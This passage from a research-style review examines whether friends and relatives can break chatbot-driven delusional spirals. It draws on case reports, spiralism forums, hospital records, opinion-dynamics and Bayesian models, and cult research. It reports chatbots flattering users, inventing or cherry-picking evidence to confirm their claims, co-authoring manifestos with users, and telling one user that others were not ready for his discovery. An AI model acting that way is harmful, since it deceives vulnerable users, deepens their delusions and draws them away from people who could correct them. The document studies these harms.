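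### Relatives who agree or give up

Other people may also fail to correct a belief because they share it. Brooks's old friends encouraged him, and in the Spanish case of folie à deux, the woman's husband and two of her children shared her delusion. Someone in a household like that has plenty of human contact but hears very little doubt. The number of friends a user has therefore does not show how much disagreement the user hears.

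Relatives can also get worn out. Marie, who belongs to the support group and whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, told NPR that she worries about raising the subject yet again with her friend or husband. She was describing the strain of talking about her mother, but constantly arguing with her mother would presumably be at least as tiring. A chatbot remains available however many times the user raises the same subject.

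### Groups of believers

Some users do find other people who want to hear about the belief. Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, read the posts of hundreds of Reddit users for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She found a recurring set of mystical ideas about AI consciousness and "the Spiral", which she named spiralism. Many of these users said they had "awakened" their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and called themselves and the chatbot a "dyad".

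In the typical course Lopez describes from the spring and summer of 2025, the user posted an introduction and a long manifesto on the chatbot's behalf after the supposed awakening. As the posts became more frequent, moderators of ordinary forums removed them. Lopez found that this did little to discourage the users and often led them to start their own forums. Rejection by strangers thus pushed them towards people who agreed with them, whereas Brooks had begun to doubt when the people he contacted did not respond.

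In the cases that CivAI's *Parasitic AI* examined, about 30% of the chatbot personas organised a project with the user, such as a forum, a website or a manifesto. This is a high rate given how much work the user had to do, but these users had already made their beliefs public, and users who kept theirs private may behave differently.

Similar stories can have opposite effects in different groups, depending less on a group's size than on how its members explain the similarity. In the Human Line Project, newcomers read about dozens of nearly identical missions and conclude that the software generates them. Gizmodo reports that spiralists also noticed how alike their chatbots' symbols and phrases were, but built a sort of religion around them. To someone who already believes an AI is trying to make contact, independent reports of the same message look like confirmation.

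In these forums, Lopez found accounts whose comments were almost entirely AI-written, and long exchanges in which two users replied to each other by pasting in their chatbots' responses. A member could believe that a dozen people had endorsed an idea when the endorsements came mostly from a few similar language models. Such a forum extends the belief feedback loop to more users without adding much independent judgement.

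The reach of these groups is uncertain. Lopez estimated that spiralism reached about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. She considers many of these cases fairly benign and psychosis the exception. Brinsa (2026), commenting on the same report in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no response. Those users may have had no real audience, in which case other believers cannot have sustained them.

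OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 provided a rough test of whether losing access to the model would end people's interest in spiralism. Posts about the subject fell sharply, which suggests that the model mattered, but Lopez found that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to it.

The test cannot separate the influence of other believers from that of other chatbots, because some users, CivAI found, tried to transfer their persona to a model such as Claude. Posts also don't measure conviction, since someone may stop posting and remain certain, or keep posting out of habit or friendship.

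### Whether isolation comes first

The sceptical view is more convincing if the belief drives users and their friends apart than if users were isolated to begin with. If a user had close friends when the spiral began and lost them because of it, those friends had a chance to intervene, but their contact with the user was not enough to stop it. If the user was already isolated, no one was there to challenge the belief, so the case is weak evidence of what friends can do.

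Users' accounts often suggest that loneliness came first. In the Human Line reports, 31.6% of users describing their own experience said they had turned to the chatbot for companionship, while other people gave that reason for 7.8% of the users they described. Relatives mostly described someone who withdrew. The two groups may be describing different stages of the same process, since users know why they started using the chatbot and relatives are more likely to notice the later withdrawal.

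The 19-year-old had been treated for social anxiety at school and was already withdrawn when doctors first saw him. Over the next six weeks, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with the chatbot. This sequence is rough, but his isolation came before his heaviest chatbot use and then grew worse. The developing psychosis could have caused both the isolation and the heavy use, since withdrawal is often an early sign of the illness.

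A personal loss can also come before a spiral. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, explains in the institution's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often begins after a triggering event, such as a breakup or the death of a loved one, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. The end of a relationship shortly before a spiral may therefore have helped trigger it, even if it later looks like a consequence.

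Surveys have found links between loneliness and heavy chatbot use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who felt socially excluded were more likely to use chatbots in problematic ways, partly because they were lonelier and more anxious about others' opinions. But a survey that measures everything at once cannot show which came first. The research also concerns compulsive use, which can occur without any false belief.

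*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases and commentaries, includes an expert commentary that lists social isolation as one condition that makes people vulnerable and social withdrawal as one possible effect. This is plausible and fits the account by Dohnány and colleagues in which a socially anxious user comes to prefer the chatbot to people. But the commentary is expert opinion and does not measure how strong either effect is.

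### What hospital records and experiments add

Hospital records cover many more patients than case reports do. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) compared the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use to 17 psychotic patients who had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. Only 18% of these 17 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much smaller share than among the 28. People may therefore be particularly vulnerable early in psychosis.

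Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Contact with clinicians therefore does not reliably prevent such an episode. However, the study included only people who received mental health care, so it cannot show how many episodes clinicians prevented. It also did not measure loneliness or record when patients withdrew from other people.

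A Danish study has similar limits. According to PsyPost, researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, told Neuroscience News that the team had seen only "the tip of the iceberg" because it could find only cases that staff had written down. He also attributes part of the rise in recorded cases over time to greater awareness of chatbots among staff. Such a search can show that harm occurs, but notes written in a crisis rarely show whether the patient was lonely six months earlier.

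Experiments can show cause and effect, but so far only in people without delusions. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that flattery from a chatbot can make other people seem slightly less rewarding before it changes how often someone sees them. Three weeks may be too short for friendships to break down, and probably few of the participants used the chatbot for ten hours a day.

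Fang and colleagues ran a longer trial in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the form of the chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This does not show that the chatbot made people lonely, because lonelier participants may have chosen to talk to it more.

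Chat logs combined with medical records could better show the order of events in people who become delusional. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' conversations with their symptoms and treatment over time. If a patient began writing about being alone months before the first delusional message, that would support the idea that isolation came first. The logs will still give only the patient's side of any quarrel with a friend or relative, so the researchers would also need to ask those people what they said and when.

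## How much outside influence a loop can absorb

Researchers can't yet match chat logs with what friends and relatives said, but they can use formal models to work out where the four views disagree and what would have to be true for each to hold. These models represent beliefs as numbers and can't establish which view is right about real people. In the simplest models, a friend with a small but steady influence keeps a user from ever becoming certain, while taking the chatbot away only freezes the belief where it is.

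### Averaging opinions

Many models of opinion change build on the DeGroot model of 1974, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

xᵢ (next) = wᵢ₁ × x₁ + wᵢ₂ × x₂ + … + wᵢₙ × xₙ

Here xᵢ is person i's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives the exact conditions for everyone to end up agreeing. There must be a single core group whose opinions reach everyone, directly or through others, and influence inside that group must not run in a strict cycle. For example, two people who each fully adopt the other's view would swap opinions forever. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) explains that when everyone agrees, they settle on a weighted average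 of their starting opinions.

A friend who can be persuaded may come to share the user's belief. Suppose the user starts at 0.8 and gives the friend's opinion a weight of 0.1, while the friend starts at 0 and gives the user's opinion a weight of 0.3. The user's starting opinion then counts three times as much as the friend's, and they eventually agree at 0.6. The user has become less certain, but the friend now mostly holds the belief, much as the secondary person does in folie à deux.

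The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness. Each person keeps some attachment, λ, to the opinion they started with:

xᵢ (next) = λᵢ × xᵢ (start) + (1 − λᵢ) × [ wᵢ₁ × x₁ + … + wᵢₙ × xₙ ]

If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and at least one person is stubborn, then opinions settle. Each person ends at a weighted average of the starting opinions, usually without full agreement. In matrix form the resting point is

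x* = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹ Λ x (start)

where W holds the weights, Λ holds the stubbornness values on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. According to Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, this is the only model of its kind that researchers have checked in a consistent series of experiments with people. Those experiments predate today's chatbots.

Someone with λ = 1 never changes their opinion. Ristache and colleagues call such people stooges, after the actors in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. They correspond to the outside anchors of the earlier sections. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) proves that the starting opinion of a person with no stubbornness has no effect on the final result if that person hears from a stubborn one, even indirectly. If the only stubborn people have completely fixed opinions, everyone else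 who hears them ends up with a mixture of those opinions.

A user can also become the fixed agent. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, model a series of discussions that each end in a vote. Anyone too far from the result refuses to move in the next discussion. In their example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0. Without this rule, the group agrees on 0.2, but with it they agree on about 0.71, because the four keep compromising with someone who does not. A family of sceptics can therefore end up closer to one convinced member's view than to their own original view if they care more about agreement than that member does.

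### One user, one chatbot and one friend

The following example applies these ideas to a belief feedback loop. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in people. A user's belief x runs from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In each round the user hears from a chatbot and a friend. The chatbot takes the user's view and moves it a fraction d of the way towards certainty, so it replies x + d(1 − x). The friend always holds 0. The user gives weights ws, wc and wh to their own view, the chatbot and the friend:

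x (next) = ws × x + wc × [ x + d(1 − x) ] + wh × 0

The belief stops moving when the chatbot's upward push, wc × d × (1 − x), equals the friend's downward pull, wh × x. Solving for x gives the resting point:

x* = wc × d / (wh + wc × d)

With wc = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the results are these:

| Weight on the friend (wh) | Resting point | Rounds to close half the gap to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11.2 |
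| 0.02 | 0.75 | 8.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

Without a friend, the user drifts to complete certainty. A friend with a fifth of the chatbot's weight (0.06 against 0.3) is enough to hold the belief at the midpoint, because only a fifth of each chatbot reply pushes the belief up. The rest repeats the user's own view.

The chatbot therefore has the same effect as a mirror combined with an agent whose opinion is fixed at 1 and whose weight is wc × d, or 0.06. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) use an equation of the same form for AI systems that rewrite people's social media posts, and describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion. Over many rounds, a sycophantic chatbot pulls the user toward 1 as steadily as a committed believer would, even though it seems to have no opinion of its own because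 it stays close to the user's.

This version of the model supports the view that other people supply the missing check, but the friend needs much more weight to restore doubt than to prevent certainty. To bring the resting point down to 0.1, the friend would need a weight of 0.54, almost twice the chatbot's. Ordinary contact could therefore stop a belief from escalating but leave the user half convinced for as long as the chatbot conversations continue.

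The equation also fits the view that disagreement works no matter who voices it. It doesn't require the friend to be human, so a second chatbot that always held 0 and had the same weight would have the same effect. But the disagreement has to continue. If a fact-check lowers the user's belief from 0.9 to 0.6 and the user then goes back to the first chatbot, the belief returns to 0.9 after about 22 rounds.

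### Taking the chatbot away

When the user stops talking to the chatbot and its weight passes to the user's own view, the equation becomes x (next) = x. The belief stops escalating, but the user remains just as certain of it. This contradicts the idea that a false belief fades without reinforcement.

The belief fades only if something pulls it back, and in the Friedkin-Johnsen model the user's own starting opinion does this. Suppose the user began at 0.1, has reached 0.9 and has a stubbornness of 0.05. After separation, the distance to the starting opinion halves about every 14 rounds, and the belief eventually returns to 0.1. The same pull acts while the chatbot is present, and even without a friend it would hold this user at 0.58 instead of 1.

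Each case in the next table starts at 0.9, uses the same weights as before, and assumes that the user always listens to the friend.

| What changes | Belief after 20 rounds | Belief in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 1 |
| One correction to 0.6, then the chatbot continues | 0.88 | 1 |
| A friend joins (wh = 0.06), the chatbot continues | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| The chatbot goes, no friend | 0.90 | 0.90 |
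| The chatbot goes, the starting opinion of 0.1 pulls the user back | 0.39 | 0.1 |
| The chatbot goes and a friend joins | 0.26 | 0 |

The friend helps more once the chatbot is gone, even if the person gives the friend's opinion the same small weight, because the chatbot no longer counteracts it. In the clinical cases, patients lost the chatbot and gained company at the same time, so a strong pull towards their old opinion would look the same as the influence of a persuasive nurse.

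The pull towards the starting opinion may also weaken during a long spiral. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed starting opinion with an anchor that moves with the person's experience. Suppose a user's belief has reached 0.9 and the anchor has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 when the user stops using the chatbot. If the belief then moves 5% of the way to the anchor in each round, and the anchor moves 2% of the way to the belief, they meet at 0.61. This user recovers only partly, while someone who stopped before the anchor had moved much would recover further. This resembles the difference between the communicated and imposed forms of folie à deux.

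### When the user stops listening

So far the friend always has some effect, however convinced the user is. The view that other people often cannot get through needs a different rule. In bounded confidence models, which *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) reviews, two people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. Person i counts person j's opinion only when

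|xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

where ε is the confidence threshold. A high threshold leads a population to consensus, while lower ones leave two opposing camps or many small groups.

Suppose the user in the example ignores anyone whose view is more than 0.6 away from their own, and adds the friend's weight to their own view when they ignore the friend. With wh = 0.06, a user who starts at 0.1 listens to the friend throughout and settles at 0.5, as before. A user who starts at 0.7 ignores the friend from the start and drifts to 1. The friend, chatbot and weights are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ because of how convinced each user already was when the friend began to object.

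The sycophantic chatbot's reply is at most 0.2 from the user's view, and the gap shrinks as the user becomes more certain. A threshold that makes the user ignore a sceptical friend therefore never blocks the chatbot's influence.

Under this rule, the friend also has to join in time. A user who starts at 0.1 and talks only to the chatbot is just below 0.6 after 13 rounds and above it after 14. A friend who joins after 13 rounds can bring the belief back to 0.5, but one who joins a round later has no effect. Even a friend who is there from the start can fail if their weight is too small. With a weight of 0.02, the friend slows the rise, but the belief still passes 0.6 in round 18, after which the friend has no influence and the belief climbs to 1. The friend needs a weight of at least 0.04 to keep this user's belief from passing 0.6.

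Someone with an intermediate opinion can influence a user who ignores a firm sceptic. If a second friend gives the belief, say, a 0.15 chance of being true, the user at 0.7 will still listen. With a weight of 0.06, this friend brings the user below 0.6 after 13 rounds. The user then listens to the sceptic again, and the two friends together lower the belief to 0.38.

A whole population usually includes many people with intermediate views. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) notes that when opinions start out evenly spread, a bounded confidence model ends with about 1/(2ε) groups. A threshold of 0.6 would normally produce a single group, because people whose views are far apart are connected through others in between. The user in the example ends up beyond the sceptical friend's influence because nobody holds a view between the friend's and the chatbot's.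 An isolated person may be in the same position even if they are no more closed-minded than other people.

These results depend heavily on the sharp cut-off. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradual version, in which weight shrinks exponentially with distance. If the friend's weight in the example were 0.06 × e^(−2x), where x is the distance, the users who started at 0.1 and 0.7 would both end at about 0.84. There would be no deadline, but the friend would help the user who started with mild suspicions much less than under the sharp cut-off.

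Experiments disagree about which rule is more accurate. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes studies in which the difference in confidence between two people, not the distance between their opinions, determined whether someone compromised or adopted the other's answer. It also describes a study of opinions on wealth redistribution in which people moved towards peers they felt close to, which supports the threshold idea. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) argues that people's reactions are too nuanced for any single cut-off to capture. If confidence matters more than distance, a hesitant friend may fail to change someone's mind when an equally sceptical but more confident one would succeed. Some models also assume that disagreement can push people's opinions further apart, but the evidence for this is disputed.

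### A user who reasons perfectly

Averaging models leave out why anyone changes their mind. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, instead model a user who treats what the chatbot reports as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability. The user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

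1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant pieces of data.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of data to the user, either impartially or sycophantically.
4. The user updates their belief as if the report were honest.

An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever, true or invented, will most increase the user's belief in the claim they just stated. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate for leading models.

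The simulated user starts out giving the true and false claims a 50% chance each. Each piece of data has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true claim and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one. For each of 11 sycophancy rates (π) from 0 to 1, the team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became deluded, meaning at least 99% certain of the false claim. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. The delusion rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising until it reached half of users at π = 1, where every reply is invented and users become certain of whichever claim they favour early on.

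A chatbot that invented data at random, without favouring the user's claim, also misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one did. This is the paper's best evidence that agreement does harm beyond that of false information. In the simulation, the difference arises because a sycophantic reply makes the user more likely to repeat the claim, which brings another reply supporting it.

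Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was a factual chatbot that could choose which true data to report but could not invent any. It caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1. The second was an informed user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them and tried to estimate how often. These users spiralled much less often, though still significantly more than the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was so frequent that they noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot.

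Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either. Informed users were more vulnerable to the factual chatbot than to the one that invented data, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it relies on selective truths. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks and another user, Eugene Torres, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

The team presents its ideal user as an upper bound on how well real people could resist spiraling. That is true of people who reason the same way but make mistakes, but less clear for stubborn people. Someone who dismisses everything a chatbot reports reasons worse than the ideal user but would never spiral.

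### What a friend's evidence would have to outweigh

With these settings, a report that points to the false claim has a 3/5 chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 2/5 chance if it is not, so one flattering reply multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5. Twelve such replies in a row raise the odds from 1 to about 130 and the user's belief from 50% to 99.2%. Eleven replies raise the belief only to 98.9%, which is not quite enough. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, about one conversation in eleven would take this direct route.

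Chandra and colleagues' model has no third party. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, add a friend who passes on impartial data one piece at a time. Suppose the user trusts this data as much as the chatbot's. Three times out of five, a piece of the friend's data divides the odds of the false claim by 1.5. The other two times, it happens to point the wrong way and multiplies the odds by 1.5. On average, each piece therefore cancels only a fifth of a flattering reply, so it takes five pieces to offset one reply. A user who has had 12 such replies would need about 60 pieces to return to 50% confidence in the claim.

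A partly sycophantic chatbot offsets some of its flattery with impartial replies. If the user now states the false claim in almost every round, the friend must supply more than 6π − 1 pieces of impartial data per chatbot reply to make the belief fall on average, where π is the sycophancy rate. That threshold is two pieces at a rate of 50% and a little over three at 70%. Users in a spiral may exchange hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot, so few friends could supply enough data.

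But a friend can offer stronger evidence than a flattering reply does. A single fact that is 130 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true would cancel all 12 flattering replies. A physicist who finds the error in a theory may have such a fact, but a worried brother usually doesn't. For an ideal reasoner, then, the number of conversations with friends matters less than hearing a decisive reason in one of them. This favours the view that disagreement works whoever voices it.

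A friend who disagrees every time would do better than an impartial one only while the user treats the objections as honest evidence. Each objection would then cancel a whole flattering reply. An informed user would notice that this friend objects whatever the facts are, and would discount the objections just as they discount constant praise. The same reasoning helps to explain why Brooks could set aside his brother's reaction.

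In this model too, separating the user from the chatbot only keeps the belief where it is, because a user who hears no new evidence has no reason to update. But it makes the friend's task much easier, because there is no new flattery to offset.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested part of this Bayesian account on people. They asked 557 participants to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a version of GPT-5.1 their guess, and it showed them another set that fitted the true rule. The researchers varied how the model chose these sets.

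| How the chatbot chose the next example | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the participant's guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The uninstructed chatbot also inflated participants' confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. Random examples, chosen without regard to the participant's guess, led to the most discoveries, about twice as many as examples chosen to contradict it. This supports the idea that independent information helps more than automatic disagreement. But more participants dropped out when the examples were random, the task took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the rule.

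### Chatbots and friends in one network

A few models do include both a chatbot and human contacts. They build on *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), which describes a single user. The belief is a log-odds value H, above zero when the user leans towards the delusion and below zero when they lean towards reality. In the symmetric case it changes as

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

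The first term is the chatbot's feedback. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The second term is the user's own tendency to return to doubt, with strength r. When a is below 2r, every belief returns to 50%. When a exceeds 2r, the 50% point becomes unstable, and the user ends up in firm belief or firm disbelief.

The equation gives an estimate of how much outside influence a loop can absorb. When r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a user on the delusional side rests at a belief of 84%, and that resting point disappears if friends or evidence push H down at a constant rate above 0.33. When a = 2.5, the user rests at 93%, and the push has to exceed 1.63. The push needed is about five times as large, although the user's belief is only nine percentage points higher.

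This model also predicts a more hopeful outcome than the averaging ones. Once the push has moved the user to the correct belief, they keep it after the push stops, because the chatbot now echoes that belief. A single intervention could therefore be enough if it is strong enough and lasts until the user's belief has changed. Real chatbots may not reinforce both beliefs equally, since an extraordinary claim gives them more to praise than a return to ordinary life does.

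*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) places many such users in a social network. Each person talks to a chatbot and is also drawn towards the average belief of their human contacts. A few well-connected people, the "teachers", may begin with the false belief but move away from it at a steady speed, whatever others think. In simulations with 1,000 people, the network stayed delusional without teachers, but the average belief eventually tipped back towards reality when a small fraction of people, chosen from the best-connected, were teachers.

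The team also limited the product of two quantities, the teachers' share of connections and the speed at which they change their minds, and asked which combination worked best. A few very well-connected teachers who changed quickly did better than many who changed slowly. This holds only if the teachers begin more deluded than the average person is at the tipping point. For teachers who were never deluded, as is true of most worried relatives, the same formula gives the opposite result, and many who change slowly tip the network sooner than a few who change quickly.

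The eventual rescue follows largely from the model's assumptions. A teacher's log-odds fall without limit, and the teacher's pull on others grows with the distance between their beliefs, so any teacher with any influence must eventually bring the others around. The model cannot test the view that people stop listening to those whose beliefs are too far from their own. That view, known as bounded confidence, assumes that influence vanishes as the distance grows. The model's formula for the tipping time also fits poorly in networks where a person's contacts mostly know one another, as in many families and groups of friends.

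In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) used language models to simulate people in 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements. Over seven rounds, each simulated person could hear from a chatbot and a simulated human contact, and remembered the last four exchanges. Chatbots instructed to agree or disagree had more influence when they also knew the person's profile. A neutral chatbot had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, arguably because similar people otherwise reinforce each other's views. Outside influence may therefore matter most for someone whose friends already share the belief.

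Such simulations probably exaggerate how easily people change their minds. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared language models with the people they were meant to imitate and found that the people changed their beliefs less. The statements in Grisold and Schneider's study were also about public policy, such as whether parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children, rather than about a user's private mission.

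*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) studied human participants. Some saw only other people's answers, while others also had a personal chatbot that argued for the accurate answer. Those with a chatbot often followed it and sought out people who agreed with it, so it changed whom they listened to as well as what they believed. In this study that helped make beliefs more accurate, but a chatbot that supported a false belief might lead its user away from sceptical friends in the same way.

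### What the models assume and how to measure it

All these models reduce a belief to one number, which most closely resembles conviction and leaves out preoccupation and distress. Most also keep the weights constant, although a friend's weight may shrink as a spiral goes on. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that other people's influence on a person may decline as AI companions make up more of that person's relationships. For averaging models with changing weights, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) notes that researchers know some conditions that guarantee that opinions settle, but not a complete set.

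Researchers could estimate the main weights by asking users to rate their conviction before and after each conversation. Suppose a user goes from 0.80 to 0.75 after talking to a friend whose conviction is 0. The conversation closed 0.05 of a gap of 0.80, so the friend's weight is about 0.063. If a chatbot session moves the same user from 0.80 to 0.81, it closes 0.01 of the remaining 0.20, so wc × d is 0.05. These two figures give a resting point of 0.44. Researchers don't need to measure wc and d separately, because the formula uses only their product.

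A single rating would be too noisy to show changes this small, so each user would have to give many. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate both weights and stubbornness from a series of opinions, by choosing the values that best predict each round from the one before. The method was applied to language models in conversation, and using it on people would require longer and more careful records.

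Measuring the listening threshold requires an experiment that varies how far the speaker's opinion is from the listener's. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) offers a starting point. Its participants answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, before and after seeing another person's answer. A version for chatbot users could vary both the distance and the speaker's confidence to find out which makes people stop listening. It would have to use harmless beliefs, because it would be unethical to strengthen a delusion to measure how well friends can weaken it.

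Researchers would have to rely on observation to study people already in a spiral. Mehta and colleagues' chat-log model could include a friend if users or relatives recorded when they talked about the belief and what each person said. The model's half-lives of a few turns describe how long one message affects the next ones, so they can't be used as the rate at which a conviction fades over weeks.

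That rate is the most important unknown for the view that separation itself breaks the loop. Weekly ratings of conviction after a company retires a model would provide an estimate. If conviction stayed level in people who gained no new source of influence, the simple averaging model would be right about them. If it fell steadily towards their old opinion, the speed of the fall would measure how strongly that opinion still influences them.

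## What outside ties do in high-control groups and conspiracy communities

For about sixty years, sociologists have studied real people whose position resembles that of the user in these models. They followed members and potential recruits of high-control groups such as the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, to learn how family and friends affected who joined, who stayed and who left. Researchers have since asked former believers in conspiracy theories similar questions. The evidence that ties inside a group keep members in is stronger than the evidence that ties outside it keep people from joining.

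### How a group limits what its members hear

The best-known account of how such control works comes from *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961), a psychiatrist's study of political re-education in Communist China. Lifton lists eight features and treats "milieu control" as the most basic, in which the authorities try to control everything a person sees, hears, reads, writes and says. They also gather information about everyone, so someone with doubts cannot safely share them, even with a friend inside the group.

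Over time the control extends to what Lifton calls a person's communication with himself. Someone who feels drawn to a forbidden idea may become guilty and afraid, which makes the idea harder to explore. Stock phrases also cut thought short. In the Chinese programmes, people could dismiss an interest in other points of view as "bourgeois mentality". Members therefore hear from fewer people outside the group and discount what those people say.

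Lifton thought this control was never complete, and he later wrote that parts of a person's earlier self may return once it ends. This fits the averaging model in which a user's starting opinion pulls them back after separation. But many of the people he interviewed had been through re-education in prison, so his account is better evidence of what extreme control looks like than of how often it works.

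A chatbot can't control what its users hear in that way. James could read a newspaper at any time, and an article eventually ended his spiral. The closer parallel is with how group members learn to discount outsiders. ChatGPT, for example, told Allan Brooks that not everyone was ready for his discovery.

### Who joins

The most direct evidence that outside ties can protect someone who is already being drawn into a high-control group comes from a 1980 study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter. It covered 104 guests at Unification Church workshops that lasted up to three weeks. About 70% left within two days, and about 9%, or nine people, joined. Those who stayed for a while and then left had stronger ties to people outside the church than those who joined did. But because so few joined, a few unusual recruits could have produced the difference.

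The British sociologist Eileen Barker found a similar dropout rate in a larger study of the church, the basis for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Her sample was unusually good because she had a complete list of the church's British members and could choose interviewees at random (Barker, 2011, *Stepping Out of the Ivory Tower*). Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

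According to Barker's review *Religious Movements* (1986), 90% of the people who attended a workshop did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. A 1984 Spectator review of Barker's book reported that only 4% of workshop guests were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that mind control could not adequately explain why people belonged to the church. Critics of such groups replied that 4% is remarkably high for a short workshop, given that those who joined gave up their ordinary lives. The two positions are compatible, since the workshops could have had little effect on most guests and a very large effect on a few.

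In a 1965 study described in Everton's *Networks and Religion*, John Lofland and Rodney Stark found that people tended to join the Unification Church when their ties to members outweighed their ties to non-members. Stark and William Bainbridge found the same kind of influence among Mormons in 1980. In the mission records they studied, about one door-to-door call in a thousand led to a conversion, compared with about half of the meetings held in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. According to a 2014 blog post, also called *Networks and Religion*, the Mormon church instructed members to make friends with people before bringing up their faith.

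Friends can therefore draw a person into a belief as well as keep them out of it. Lofland and Stark proposed that converts must meet seven conditions, including weak ties to people outside the group. Snow and Phillips tested this theory on converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and criticised it in *The Lofland Stark Conversion Model*. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies of conversion in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* and singled out only two of the conditions, close bonds with members and intensive interaction with them. If they are right, someone with good friends outside a group can still join it.

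A close family may not offer much protection either. *Family Environment as a Factor in Vulnerability* compared families in which one child had joined a cult with families in which none had, and found that family life made little difference. The study relied on parents' memories, and parents may describe their family as closer than it was. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that recruits typically joined within a year of a stressful event.

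Most of this recruitment research does not apply to chatbots, because nobody has to befriend a user before the conversations begin. Galanter's comparison is more relevant because it concerns people who were already becoming interested. It suggests that a user's friends may matter most in the first weeks of a spiral, but it does not show what those friends would have to do.

### Who stays and who leaves

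Stark and Bainbridge also studied a group that expected the end of the world very soon and had grown mainly through family ties. Everton reports how many members left early:

| Member's ties within the group | Share who left |
|---|---|
| Close relative of a leader | 14% |
| Related to a leader's relatives, for instance by marriage | 25% |
| No relatives in the group | About two-thirds |

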